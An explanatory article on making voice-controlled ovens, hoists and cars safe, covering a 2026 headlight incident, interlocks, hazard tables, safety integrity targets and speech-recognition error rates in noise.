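# Safe control of appliances and industrial machines by spoken and natural-language commands

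## How a spoken sentence becomes a physical action

Voice control lets people use ordinary spoken sentences to make a device do something physical, such as heat an oven, unlock a door or lower a load. Three programs, together called the language layer, translate the sentence into a command. A wake-word detector waits for a trigger phrase, a speech recogniser turns the sound after it into text, and a third program, now often a language model, works out the requested action from the text. The command then goes to parts that the machine would need anyway, such as a controller, relays, and a motor or heating element. The language layer sometimes passes on a request that nobody made, and the product's safety then depends on how the rest of the machine responds.

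On the night of 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20, a small electric SUV from the Chinese group Geely, hit a highway barrier after its headlights went out. According to the driver's account in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), a spoken request to turn off the reading light also switched off the headlights. The driver reportedly asked by voice for the headlights to be turned back on and was told that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported no injuries.

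The evidence for this incident includes dashcam footage and an admission from the manufacturer, as Ismail (2026) points out in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*. Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20, and announced a software update sent to the cars over the air (Gasgoo, *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*, 2026). Since the update, only the manual control can switch off the headlights while the car is moving. Mu Jun's confirmation does not cover the failed attempts to turn the headlights back on, for which the source is still the driver.

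Owners of other cars then tried it themselves. Some Zeekr models and the Deepal S05 obeyed "turn off all lights" while moving, while Tesla's system told drivers to park first and Xiaomi's required the car to be in Park, according to Internet Info Agency's (2026) round-up. These informal tests don't show how common the fault is. Ismail points out that cars mostly blocked commands that named the headlights, but some models accepted a vaguer command about all the lights. Someone seems to have foreseen the danger and blocked the obvious wording, but a different wording reached the same lamps. Chinese regulators have since planned limits on voice control of functions such as headlights, according to City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026), and an October draft would require physical controls for lights, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter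 car design, testing rules* (2026).

### A range and a hoist

Two invented machines serve as examples throughout, and all their figures are illustrative assumptions. One is an electric range in a home kitchen, with four surface elements, an oven that goes up to 250 °C, and a microphone. The other is an electric hoist in a workshop, which lifts up to 500 kg and lowers at 8 metres a minute. Its operator wears a headset and says things like "down a bit" and "stop".

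The oven and the hoist leave very different amounts of time to notice a mistake. The oven needs perhaps ten minutes to reach 200 °C. If the hoist's language layer takes 1.5 seconds from the end of the word "stop" to signal the motor, the load comes down another 20 centimetres, enough to crush a hand.

### One command, stage by stage

Suppose someone in the kitchen says the wake word and then "preheat the oven to 200".

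| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detector | Continuous sound from the microphone | A signal that the trigger phrase occurred |
| Speech recogniser | The sound that follows, until the speech ends | The text "preheat the oven to 200" |
| Interpretation | The text | An action with its details: set temperature, oven, 200 |
| Device command | The action and its details | A structured message to the range |
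| Controller firmware | The message, and readings from the oven's temperature sensor | On and off signals to a relay |
| Heating element | Electric current | Heat |

The open-source home-automation project Home Assistant publishes how its voice assistant works, which makes the first three stages easy to inspect. Its wake-word detector originally ran on a central computer, so the microphone unit had to stream sound to it constantly. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) explains that a later version runs on the unit itself. The typical mistake at this stage is a false activation, in which the device treats sound that was not addressed to it as a command. For example, a cooking programme on television might turn on the oven, even if every later stage works correctly.

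After the trigger phrase, the software marks where speech starts and stops, and the recogniser converts the speech to text. In Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines*, the documented output of this stage is only the text. Later stages therefore lose the speaker's hesitation, as well as any doubt the recogniser had between "two hundred" and "one hundred", unless a designer passes that doubt on separately.

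If the recording stops before the user says the temperature, the text may read "preheat the oven", which is still a valid command. In Google's *Smart Home Oven Guide*, that phrase alone becomes an instruction to switch the oven on, while the same phrase with a temperature becomes an instruction to set that temperature. The oven therefore heats to the manufacturer's default temperature, with no error message about the missing number.

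The software has to fill in what the speaker left out, such as the unit for "200". Google's command carries the temperature in Celsius, so a request for 350 °F is sent as 176.67 (Google's *Smart Home TemperatureControl Trait Schema* gives the example). Before sending the command, the software must therefore decide whether the speaker means 200 °C or 200 °F, which is about 93 °C. A range check wouldn't catch a wrong choice on the sample oven in Google's guide, because both temperatures are within its permitted range of 65 to 288 °C. "The oven" may also be ambiguous, because the preheating command in LG's developer documentation includes a field for the upper or lower compartment.

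In Google's format, the range receives the command SetTemperature with the value 200. The sample reply reports success, a target of 200 and a current temperature of 100. "Success" here means that the range accepted the value, and is no evidence that anyone wanted it.

In Amazon's equivalent, described in *Alexa.Cooking.TemperatureController Interface 3*, Alexa checks the requested temperature against the range the manufacturer has declared. If the manufacturer hasn't declared one, the manufacturer's own code has to check the request. Remote starting is off by default, so Alexa sends the settings and then prompts the user to press start on the appliance. This is less convenient, but a person standing at the oven might notice a plastic tray inside.

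The firmware, the software built into the appliance, stores the target temperature, compares it with the sensor reading, and switches the heating element on and off to keep the oven near that temperature. It can also have its own limits. For example, the chip maker Espressif documents a software component for temperature-controlled cabinets that has a minimum and a maximum setting. The call that changes the minimum fails once the device has started its connection to Matter, a shared smart-home standard. The firmware receives only the target temperature, so it gets the same 200 whether the speaker said "two hundred" or the recogniser misheard.

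### Three designs for the language layer

The oldest design uses fixed intents with slots. An intent is an action that the designer defined in advance, such as "set oven temperature", and a slot is a blank to fill in, such as the number of degrees. Home Assistant's built-in software matches the text to an intent, and a separate component carries it out. Amazon's *How to Control Your Cooking Devices with the Smart Home Skill API* (2018) describes a commercial version for microwaves, in which Alexa picks from a set of cooking commands and asks follow-up questions when details are missing. This design has a major safety advantage because the designer can list everything the language layer could ever request, test it all, and leave out the dangerous items. A sentence that matches no intent triggers no action. But people don't always phrase requests the way the designer expected, so "get the oven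 ready for pizza" may well fail.

A language model that calls device functions can handle the pizza request. The manufacturer supplies descriptions of the available functions, and the model writes a call to one of them with the values filled in. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for robots. The model breaks a request such as "clean the kitchen" into steps, a translation module turns the steps into function calls or scripts, the hardware executes them, and sensor data go back to the model so it can correct the plan.

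How much predictability this gives up depends on what the surrounding software will execute. The designer knows the worst command the model can issue if the software runs only calls from a short list, but not if it runs whatever script the model writes. Even a call on the list can be unsafe, because its safety depends on the state of the physical world. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward," which is harmless in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff. Similarly, the hoist's "down a bit" becomes dangerous whenever someone walks under the hook.

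Many products combine the two designs. Home Assistant can fall back on a language model when a command doesn't match its fixed intents, and its *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025) praises such models for working out misunderstood words. This is a clear benefit with a lamp but less clearly one with a range, because the model has to guess what a garbled sentence meant, and the appliance receives that guess in the same form as a clearly heard command.

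In the third design, a single model takes the audio and produces the function call directly, with no text in between. It can use information that a transcript drops, such as the alarm in a shouted "no", but its failures are harder to diagnose. Home Assistant's *Assist pipeline* has a debugging option that saves the audio sent to the speech recogniser, so a developer can play the recording, read the text and see which step failed. With an audio model, the developer has only the recording and the action. The developer can also ask the model for a transcript, but that is a separate output, and the model may not have based the action on it.

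### Where the trouble enters

Misrecognition starts in the language layer, when the software mishears a clear command or gets the words right but the meaning wrong. Ambiguity starts with the speaker. "Turn on the front burner" fits two of the range's four elements, even if the software recognises every word correctly. Hostile input comes from someone else, as adversarial audio or prompt injection. Adversarial audio is sound, or a signal that the microphone registers as sound, made to trigger an action the user didn't ask for. Prompt injection plants instructions in text that a language model reads.

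Any of these can lead to a wrong action, a physical action that the authorised user did not intend, but they need largely different remedies. Better microphones and more training data reduce misrecognition, but they don't resolve the ambiguity between the two front burners, where the device needs to ask which one the user means. A low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker, who will search for a sound that works.

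Reports on the Z20 leave it unclear whether the software misheard the command or misinterpreted it. City News Service reports that the assistant took "turn off the reading light" to mean "turn off all lighting". If so, it probably recognised the words correctly but misinterpreted them. Internet Info Agency (2026) later gave the spoken words as "turn off all reading lights" and the car's version as "turn off all vehicle lights". With that wording, the speech recogniser could have caused the error by mishearing one word. The speaker may also have said something looser, like "turn off the lights", meaning the lamp overhead, and later remembered it as more precise than it was. There is no evidence for that, but it would make the command ambiguous and the software much less to blame. The reports also disagree on who spoke. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026)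 says a passenger set off the command by accident.

The driver cannot tell these apart. Doing so would require the recording and the transcript, but the press had only the driver's account and a dashcam video.

The failed rescue has the same problem, because an engineer would start looking for the fault in a different place depending on which report is correct. InsideEVs reports that the car answered that the operation could not be completed. If so, the assistant had received a request and a later stage didn't carry it out. Internet Info Agency instead describes repeated attempts to wake the assistant with no response, which would put the fault at the first stage.

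### Safe states, safety functions and interlocks

Lynk & Co's repair acts on the headlights, the last step in the chain, so it doesn't depend on answering any of these questions. It works whether the cause is a misheard word, a vague request or a malicious passenger. Safety engineers had terms for this kind of measure long before voice control.

A **safe state** is the condition of a device in which the hazard in question is controlled. For the oven's element this means off, although the oven stays hot for a while. For a car on a dark road it means headlights on. For the hoist it usually means that the load hangs still with the brake closed, so cutting the power is safe only if the brake then closes by itself. The safe state depends on the hazard, so the same machine can have more than one. Holding the hoist's load still is wrong, for example, once it has come down on someone's foot.

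A **safety function** brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazard. One example is a cut-out that disconnects an oven's heating element above a fixed temperature. It works the same way whether a stuck relay or a misheard number caused the overheating. Safety functions can also fail, so engineers use scales called safety integrity level (SIL) and performance level (PL) to specify how rarely they may fail dangerously.

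An **interlock** blocks an action unless a physical condition holds. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. Xiaomi's requirement that the car be in Park is another interlock, and the updated Z20 effectively has one, since a spoken command can no longer switch off its headlights while it is moving. Gasgoo describes the general form as a "safety gate" between the voice system and the lamps, which checks the car's speed and whether it is day or night before letting a command through. The hoist could have an interlock that prevents lowering while a floor sensor detects a person under the load.

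A list of forbidden phrases fails when someone finds a phrase that isn't on it, as apparently happened with "turn off all lights" in the owners' tests. An interlock depends on a sensor reading, so rewording the request makes no difference, provided that every route to the lamps passes through the interlock.

None of this is difficult to build, and Gasgoo says the same about the gate, but someone has to decide beforehand which actions need a gate. According to Gasgoo, the car's software had come to treat the headlights as a generic switch, like everything else a voice command could reach.

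## Rating the harm each command can do

To decide which actions need a gate, a designer first needs a list of everything the language layer can request. The list should contain device commands, because people can phrase a request in endless ways but the controller accepts a limited set of messages. A system with fixed intents already has such a list. If a language model calls functions, the list should include every function and the range of values it accepts. If the model writes its own scripts, the list has to cover every command the controller will obey, which may include some that nobody meant to offer, such as a command to enter service mode.

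Each action then needs a rating for each state of the device. Suppose the range accepts twelve actions and has four states that matter: cold and empty, cold with something stored in the oven, hot with someone in the kitchen, and hot with nobody there. That makes 48 combinations, most of which a team can dismiss in seconds.

Commands that move several things at once need their own rows. According to Salazar's *Development Considerations for Implementing a Voice-Controlled Spacecraft System*, space shuttle astronauts could park all four payload cameras by saying "stow cameras". Crews liked these commands, but a later flight showed that crews could not pause one or see its progress. A group command should get the rating of the most dangerous action it includes, so a car maker would give "turn off all lights" the same rating as "turn off the headlights".

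Harm here means injury or damage to people's health, to property, or to the environment, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) takes both definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that use electronics. Machine designers usually split the probability further. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives three factors from ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks: how often people are in the danger area, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could still avoid the harm. The assessment has to include foreseeable misuse and people who never operate the machine, such as a toddler in the kitchen.

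### Finding wrong actions with guide words

A designer who fills in the list from memory will mostly think of failures that have already happened somewhere. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps to find others. As IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) describes it, a team from several disciplines takes each part of a design, states what it should do, and uses a fixed set of guide words to imagine how it might deviate. Engineers first used the method on processing plants, with combinations such as "more pressure" and "no flow". It suits almost anything that flows, including data and sequences of activities, and engineers also use it to find errors in software logic, according to Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*.

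For the hoist command "lower half a metre", "no" means the hoist ignores the command, which is harmless here but could be fatal if the command were "stop". "More" means the load goes down too far, perhaps because the recogniser dropped a word and produced "lower a metre". "Reverse" means the load goes up. "Other than" covers a different action or a different machine, such as the second hoist across the workshop. "As well as" covers an extra action besides the right one, as in the Lynk & Co driver's account. "Part of" covers a command that lost its ending, like "preheat the oven" without the temperature.

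IEC has a separate set of guide words for timing and order. "Late" is the critical one for the hoist, because it moves another 20 centimetres even after a perfectly recognised "stop". The shuttle crews had a milder version of this problem when they found it harder to track a place on Earth with a camera by voice than with the switch panel. "Early" would apply if the hoist acted on "down" while the operator was still saying "down... no, wait". "After" applies when a command waits in a queue and the hoist carries it out once someone has walked under the load.

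When applied to speech, the method misses false activations, because it starts from an intended action and a false activation has none. The team can cover these by treating silence as a command to do nothing, then asking what happens if the device does each item on the list instead.

### The hazard table

The table below shows eight of the resulting rows. Severity follows the four-point scale that Lundteigen reproduces from IEC 62061, a standard for the safety functions of machines: 1 for first aid, 2 for treatment by a doctor, 3 for a broken limb or lost finger, and 4 for death or the loss of an eye or arm. The last column rates the chance of avoiding harm in the standard's terms: probable, rarely or impossible. The scale is for machinery, so for the range it is useful only for ranking commands against each other. All the entries are illustrative assumptions, as is the lifting magnet that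 the hoist uses for steel plates.

| Command | Device state | Worst wrong action | Severity | Exposure | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oven to 200" | Empty, cook in the kitchen | Oven heats to 250 °C | 1 | Daily | Probable |
| "Oven to 200" | Plastic tray inside, household asleep | Oven starts unasked and the tray catches fire | 4 | A few nights a year | Rarely |
| "Front left on" | Chopping board on the front right element | Front right heats and the board catches fire | 4 | Weekly | Probable |
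| "Fan off" | Oven at 250 °C | The oven's own cooling fan stops and the cupboards around it overheat | 4 | Weekly | Rarely |
| "Down a bit" | Hand between load and bench | Load keeps going down | 3 | Four times a shift | Rarely |
| "Stop" | Load coming down on someone | Hoist doesn't react | 4 | Four times a shift | Rarely |
| "Magnet off" | Steel plate at head height | Plate falls | 4 | Four times a shift | Impossible |
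| "Magnet off" | Steel plate flat on the floor | Plate comes free where it lies | None | Hourly | Not needed |

The two oven rows have the same command and the same number, but one leads to a mild burn and the other to a house fire. The sound and text of the command are no help in telling them apart, because the harm depends on what is inside the oven and who is awake, which a microphone can't reliably establish.

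Some "off" commands can cause harm, so it isn't safe to let all of them through without checks. Skipping the checks works well for a heating element, because a range that failed to switch off when told to would be worse than one that occasionally switched off by mistake and spoiled the food. But switching off is dangerous for headlights on a dark road, a fan that keeps a hot oven from overheating its surroundings, or a magnet holding a load. A plate dropped from 1.8 metres lands in about 0.6 seconds, which is too soon for anyone to say "stop", even before the hoist has to process the command. Power cuts pose the same problem. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, warn that a voltage failure can endanger the safe state of a machine, particularly one that holds a load in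 the air.

The table also shows which spoken commands aren't worth having. ISO 12100 puts inherently safe design ahead of added protective devices, and puts warnings and training last. Cooks have no reason to control the oven's cooling fan by voice, so the manufacturer can leave that command out. The magnet's release command is harder to leave out, because the operator needs to release plates, and the command is harmless once they are on the floor.

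### Speech recognition in air traffic control

SESAR, a European research programme on air traffic management, formally assessed a speech recogniser in this way. The recogniser processed radio conversation between controllers and pilots and displayed the results on the controller's screen. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) examines four uses: highlighting an aircraft when its pilot speaks, highlighting an aircraft when the controller addresses it, listing the controller's commands, and entering those commands on the aircraft's radar label for the controller to accept, correct or reject.

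The team walked through each use with air traffic experts, following diagrams of who does what in which order. They found eight functional hazards, which roughly match "no", "other than" and "late", and then used fault trees to trace the causes.

| Hazard | Main requirements drawn from it |
|---|---|
| Callsign or command appears late | Callsign within 1 second of the end of the transmission; other output within 2 seconds for 99.9% of utterances; an off switch |
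| Pilot speaks, no aircraft lights up | Highlight recognised callsigns, but none with low confidence |
| Controller speaks, no aircraft lights up | The same |
| Pilot speaks, wrong aircraft lights up | Under 5% wrong commands and over 75% recognised for pilots; no low-confidence callsigns |
| Controller speaks, wrong aircraft lights up | Under 2.5% wrong and over 85% recognised for controllers; standard phrases |
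| Command missed | Manual entry and correction; over 85% recognised |
| Wrong command shown, or one never given | Reject button and manual correction; under 2.5% wrong |
| Command shown against the wrong aircraft | Under 2.5% wrong; existing tools that monitor clearances |

SESAR's severity scale runs from accidents, which must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, to events with no immediate effect on safety, which may occur any number of times. Three controllers, together with designers and safety experts, rated the hazards in a workshop and judged none of them significant for safety. The requirements are therefore based on what controllers need to do their work. The 2.5% is a usability limit, so it would be a mistake to use it as a safety limit in the specification of a hoist.

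One of these ratings looks too mild. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a controller might give a clearance to the wrongly highlighted aircraft, which would then change course. They expect existing monitoring tools to catch the error before it becomes dangerous. The tools may well do so, but the rating then depends on equipment outside the recogniser.

Two simulations followed. In the Spanish one, with two controllers, the screen highlighted only callsigns that the recogniser had recognised in full and matched to the flight plans. It never highlighted the wrong aircraft, but the controllers said they would prefer more highlighted callsigns, even with an occasional mistake. In the Austrian one, twelve controllers handled simulated arrivals at Vienna with and without the recogniser. For commands that belong on the radar label, the recogniser got 92.5% right and 2.4% wrong, just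 inside the limit.

The labels were also more accurate with the recogniser, with 219 of 6,400 commands staying wrong or missing, against 617 of 6,320 when controllers entered everything by mouse. (Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give the second share as 11.6%, but their counts give 9.8%.) Time spent on the labels fell from 12,700 seconds to 405. This is good evidence that a recogniser with a few per cent of errors can beat the manual method it replaces. The evidence that controllers catch its mistakes is weaker, since they corrected only about half of the entries it had missed or got wrong. The system also accepted any value that the controller had not rejected within ten seconds.

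The result doesn't carry over to the hoist, because the hoist's recogniser moves the load. In air traffic control, the pilot acts on what the controller said by radio, and the recogniser only fills in a label. At an assumed 40 commands an hour, an error rate of 2.5% would mean one wrong movement of the hoist every hour.

SESAR's requirements also have an exemption that would be dangerous in a workshop. The recogniser has to handle different types of command about equally well, except for types that make up less than roughly 1% of use. An emergency "stop", the most important command, may be rarer than that.

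### Errors without a fault

Functional safety engineering has traditionally concentrated on two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out or break, for example when a relay's contacts weld together. Systematic failures have a definite cause, such as a programming error, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the product can remove them.

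ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, also covers cases where nothing has broken and the software works as designed, but performs too poorly for the task. The usual example is a car camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/IEC refers to this standard for performance limitations and notes that it has an annex on machine learning.

Speech recognition errors mostly occur while the equipment is working as built. On shuttle mission STS-41, the recogniser compared each spoken command with samples that the astronauts had recorded on the ground. In orbit, its accuracy fell by about 10% for one astronaut and about 30% for the other. Salazar names the microphone and the cabin environment among the causes. The equipment had been working as built, and average accuracy rose to 97% after the astronauts recorded new samples in orbit.

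Salazar also argues that speech recognition will never reach 100% accuracy, since people don't either, and Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues rule out an error rate of zero for any recogniser that still recognises a useful share of what people say. The usual remedies for faults, such as adding a second relay in case the first one sticks, help less with these errors because a second copy of the same recogniser will mishear the same word.

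The boundary with systematic failure isn't sharp. If a recogniser mishears Scottish speakers because its training recordings included none, one could fairly call that a design fault, and better recordings would reduce it. But some errors would remain after any amount of retraining, and the rest of the machine has to be safe despite them.

### A target for the hoist

ISO 13849-1, the most familiar standard for machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, while IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels. Lundteigen gives the correspondence between the two scales. The third column converts each upper limit into years of continuous running.

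| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | Over 1 year | None |
| b | 3 to 10 | Over 11 years | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | Over 38 years | 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Over 114 years | 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | Over 1,140 years | 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which is ten times stricter than SIL 3. Railway signalling uses SIL 4, but IEC 62061 excludes it. For a function that acts less than once a year on average, as an oven's over-temperature cut-out might, IEC 61508 counts failures per demand instead of per hour. SIL 2 then means that the function fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed. Every level also requires the designer to take measures against systematic failures, including software errors.

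One of the hoist's safety functions stops the load from coming down on a person. Before working out a level for this function, the manufacturer should check for a type-C standard, which is a standard written for that specific type of machine. Its requirements take precedence, as ISO (2026) confirms in a draft of ISO 13849-2, the companion standard on validation. If no type-C standard specifies the level, ISO 13849-1 provides a risk graph, which is a decision tree with three questions.

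**Severity** is S2, serious and normally irreversible injury, because a 500 kg load can kill or maim. S1 covers slight injuries that heal.

**Exposure.** According to the guide by Hauke and colleagues, which covers the 2015 edition, the rating is F2 (frequent exposure) if people enter the danger area more often than once every 15 minutes. Otherwise it is F1, provided that they spend no more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Suppose a hoist runs for two hours of a shift, and someone is under the load four times in that shift for half a minute each time. The total of two minutes is below the six-minute limit, so the rating is F1.

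**Avoidance** is the least obvious rating. The load comes down at about 13 centimetres a second, so someone standing upright and watching it could step aside, which supports P1 (avoidable under specific conditions). An operator guiding the load into place with both hands, eyes on the workpiece, has much less chance, since a gap of 5 centimetres closes in under 0.4 seconds. The cautious rating is therefore P2 (scarcely possible to avoid). Shouting "stop" doesn't count, because Hauke and colleagues allow only physical means of escape at this point and exclude the control system, which may be what failed.

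S2, F1 and P2 lead to performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The result would be level c with P1, or level e with frequent exposure. Voice control may raise these ratings because an operator with a headset has both hands free to hold the load, whereas two-hand controls, which are common on presses, keep the operator's hands away from the danger.

The standard lets a designer lower the result by one level if reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines shows that the dangerous event is improbable. The designer should not lower the result for the voice-controlled hoist, because it has no long accident record and its language layer adds a new way for the load to move without anyone asking.

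IEC 62061 scores the probability of the dangerous event separately, which shows the effect of the language layer more clearly. The hoist gets 4 points for exposure, 3 for a "possible" event and 3 for harm that people can rarely avoid. At the highest severity, this total of 10 requires SIL 2. Lundteigen gives the same scores to the door switch of a circular saw. If speech errors make the event "likely" instead of "possible", the total rises to 11, which requires SIL 3. Level d is therefore a reasonable target for the hoist only if the designer keeps unintended movements fairly rare.

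The language layer can't meet such a target on its own. If it causes one wrong movement an hour, as in the example above, and someone is under the load in only one in a thousand of those cases, that is still a thousand dangerous events in a million hours. Level d allows fewer than one. The function that protects the person therefore has to work without relying on the recogniser's output.

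## Measuring recognition errors and the wrong actions they cause

Suppliers of speech recognisers usually quote a word error rate. A tester compares the transcript with what the speaker said, counts the words that the recogniser replaced, dropped or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. (The result can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.)

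Word error rate gives every word the same weight. Suppose the hoist's operator says "okay, lower half a metre please". If the recogniser drops "okay" and "please", the word error rate is 33%, but the hoist still does what the operator wanted. If it drops only "half", the rate is 17%, but the load goes down twice as far as intended. *WER is Unaware* (2025) describes the same problem in medicine, where one misheard negation or drug name can reverse the meaning of an otherwise accurate transcript.

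Scores based on meaning can also mislead if they average over the parts of a command. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested eight language models on 500 air traffic instructions. The best model without extra help, GPT-5.4, scored 0.74 out of 1 on a standard measure of extracted details, but it got every action and detail right in only 44% of the instructions. Some of these failures are technicalities, such as a heading filed under the neighbouring action, but others are serious. If a model drops the condition from "climb to FL350 after RIVER", what remains is a valid instruction to climb immediately.

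Word error rate is a reasonable way to shortlist recognisers. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) found that two measures of meaning mostly rose and fell with it. But word error rate can make a product look worse than it is. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding noise to spoken requests only modestly changed the accuracy of the resulting function calls. A safety assessment needs a count of wrong actions, which can't be calculated from word errors.

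### Four rates to measure

Salazar recommends scoring command accuracy in the real task. A command succeeds only if the system recognises it and responds correctly, with no partial credit. Scoring free-form speech requires judging whether the system preserved the meaning. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to make this judgement and reports the share of sentences whose meaning changed. Testing the hoist doesn't require this judgement, because its controller accepts a short list of messages and a tester can check whether the right one arrived.

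| Measure | What the tester counts | Example on the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| Command error rate | Share of clear commands that lead to a different action, or to the right action with a wrong detail | "Up a bit" lowers the load |
| Hazardous substitution rate | Share of clear commands that lead to a different action which could injure someone | "Up a bit" lowers the load onto a hand |
| Missed commands | Share of clear commands that have no effect | The load keeps going down after "stop" |
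| False activations | Number per hour of sounds not addressed to the device that it treats as commands | A radio starts the hoist |

False activations are counted per hour because they occur without a command and so can't be measured as a share of commands. A missed command is usually only a nuisance, but a missed "stop" also counts as a wrong action because the load keeps moving after the operator has tried to stop it.

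The tester has to check the whole exchange, not just the outcome. Ivry and colleagues describe an assistant that hears "fifteen Oak Street" as "fifty", orders a delivery to the wrong address, and then cancels and replaces the order when the user objects. They score this as a failure, even though the delivery ends up at the right address. They also fail an assistant that never heard the number but guessed it correctly. Both rules suit the hoist, because a wrong movement may crush someone's hand before it is corrected, and an assistant that guesses correctly once may guess wrong the next time.

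### From error rates to hazardous actions per hour

These measurements combine into a single figure:

*hazardous wrong actions per hour = (commands per hour × share wrongly executed × share of those that are hazardous) + hazardous false activations per hour*

Suppose the hoist receives 30 commands an hour and carries out 1% of them wrongly, and that 5% of the wrong actions are hazardous. Without counting false activations, that is 30 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.015 hazardous wrong actions an hour, or about one every 67 hours of use. All three inputs are illustrative assumptions. The 5% is higher than the one in a thousand assumed earlier for someone standing under the load, because it includes anyone within reach, such as an operator guiding the load by hand.

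Performance level d, the target for the function that protects people from the hoist's load, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The language layer's rate of 0.015 an hour is about 15,000 times that limit. If better recognition were the only safeguard, it would have to keep the hoist from carrying out more than one command in 1.5 million wrongly.

Halving the recogniser's errors halves the formula's result. That helps, but it is a small reduction compared with a factor of 15,000. The share of wrong actions that are hazardous can fall much further, for example if the hoist can't lower at all while someone is underneath.

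### Noise and distance

The 1% in the example would be hard to achieve in a loud workshop. In *The Effect of Different Occupational Background Noises on Voice Recognition Accuracy*, Li, Yerebakan and colleagues mixed recordings of 35 single words, such as "up", "down" and "stop", with white noise and six kinds of work noise, including hammering, pile driving and a chainsaw. They used each noise at five volumes and tested two recognisers, a small neural network and a larger one with a noise-removal step. Without noise, the recognisers identified 89% and 91% of the words correctly. With the noise of a weeder at the highest volume, those figures fell to 15% and 17%.

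The study dates from 2022 and its recognisers are obsolete, but two of its lessons about testing still apply. Both recognisers made fewer errors in white noise, a steady hiss that testers often use, than in most of the work noises, so a test with white noise alone will make a product seem more accurate than it would be at work. The errors were also concentrated in particular pairs of words. The better recogniser heard "no" as "go" 29 times, and "up" and "stop" were also commonly confused, which would be especially dangerous on a hoist.

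A confusion matrix, a table of the commands spoken against the commands recognised, shows such pairs. Salazar advises making one first in quiet and then in realistic noise, with enough repetitions for the differences to be statistically significant. He also warns that "stop", the traditional emergency word, is a fairly poor choice acoustically because its "s" and "p" carry little sound energy.

Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, tested ten spoken commands, again including "stop", on a microphone mounted on a drone. Their recogniser, trained on clean speech, got 98% of words right in quiet. When the rotor noise was as strong as the speech, accuracy fell to 61%, and the recogniser also reported a word in every clip that contained only rotor noise. Training the same network on noise from a different drone raised accuracy to about 90%.

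Extra microphones can also reduce missed trigger phrases. In the laboratory tests reported in *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025), a detector with one microphone missed 26.7% of the phrases when the noise had ten times the power of the speech. A detector with noise cancellation across several microphones missed 0.1%. When the noise had a hundred times the power of the speech, the detector with noise cancellation still missed 16.8%.

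The hoist's operator has a microphone near the mouth, but the range has to pick up speech from across the kitchen. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distance increases recognition errors. They recorded 15 people in a room without echoes, then simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms, with the speaker about four metres from the microphone on average. The table gives word error rates for the 15 leading systems they tested.

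| Condition | Average | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, little noise | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, heavy noise | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The systems' close-up scores differ by less than two percentage points, while their scores in heavy noise differ by almost 29, so the close-up scores are of little use for choosing between them. Walking around while speaking raised error rates by another one to three points on average. The simulation seems trustworthy, since error rates in a simulated office were on average within about two points of those in the real one. Saini and colleagues tested only publicly released models, so the results don't cover commercial services that run on the supplier's own servers.

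Short commands are also hard to recognise. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven widely used recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Transcribe, on English utterances of fewer than six words. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. They suggest that short clips contain little acoustic information, that models which rely heavily on word probabilities guess the rest, and that developers often leave very short clips out of the training data. Human listeners averaged a 4.7% error rate on a sample drawn from the whole benchmark, so most of the recordings were intelligible.

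These numbers are alarming for a product controlled by words like "stop", but they come from recognisers that must choose among all the words in a language. Telling only ten commands apart is much easier, as the 98% in the drone study shows. This is a good reason to give the hoist a small fixed vocabulary, even if a general recogniser has a lower word error rate on long sentences.

### Accents, age and impaired speech

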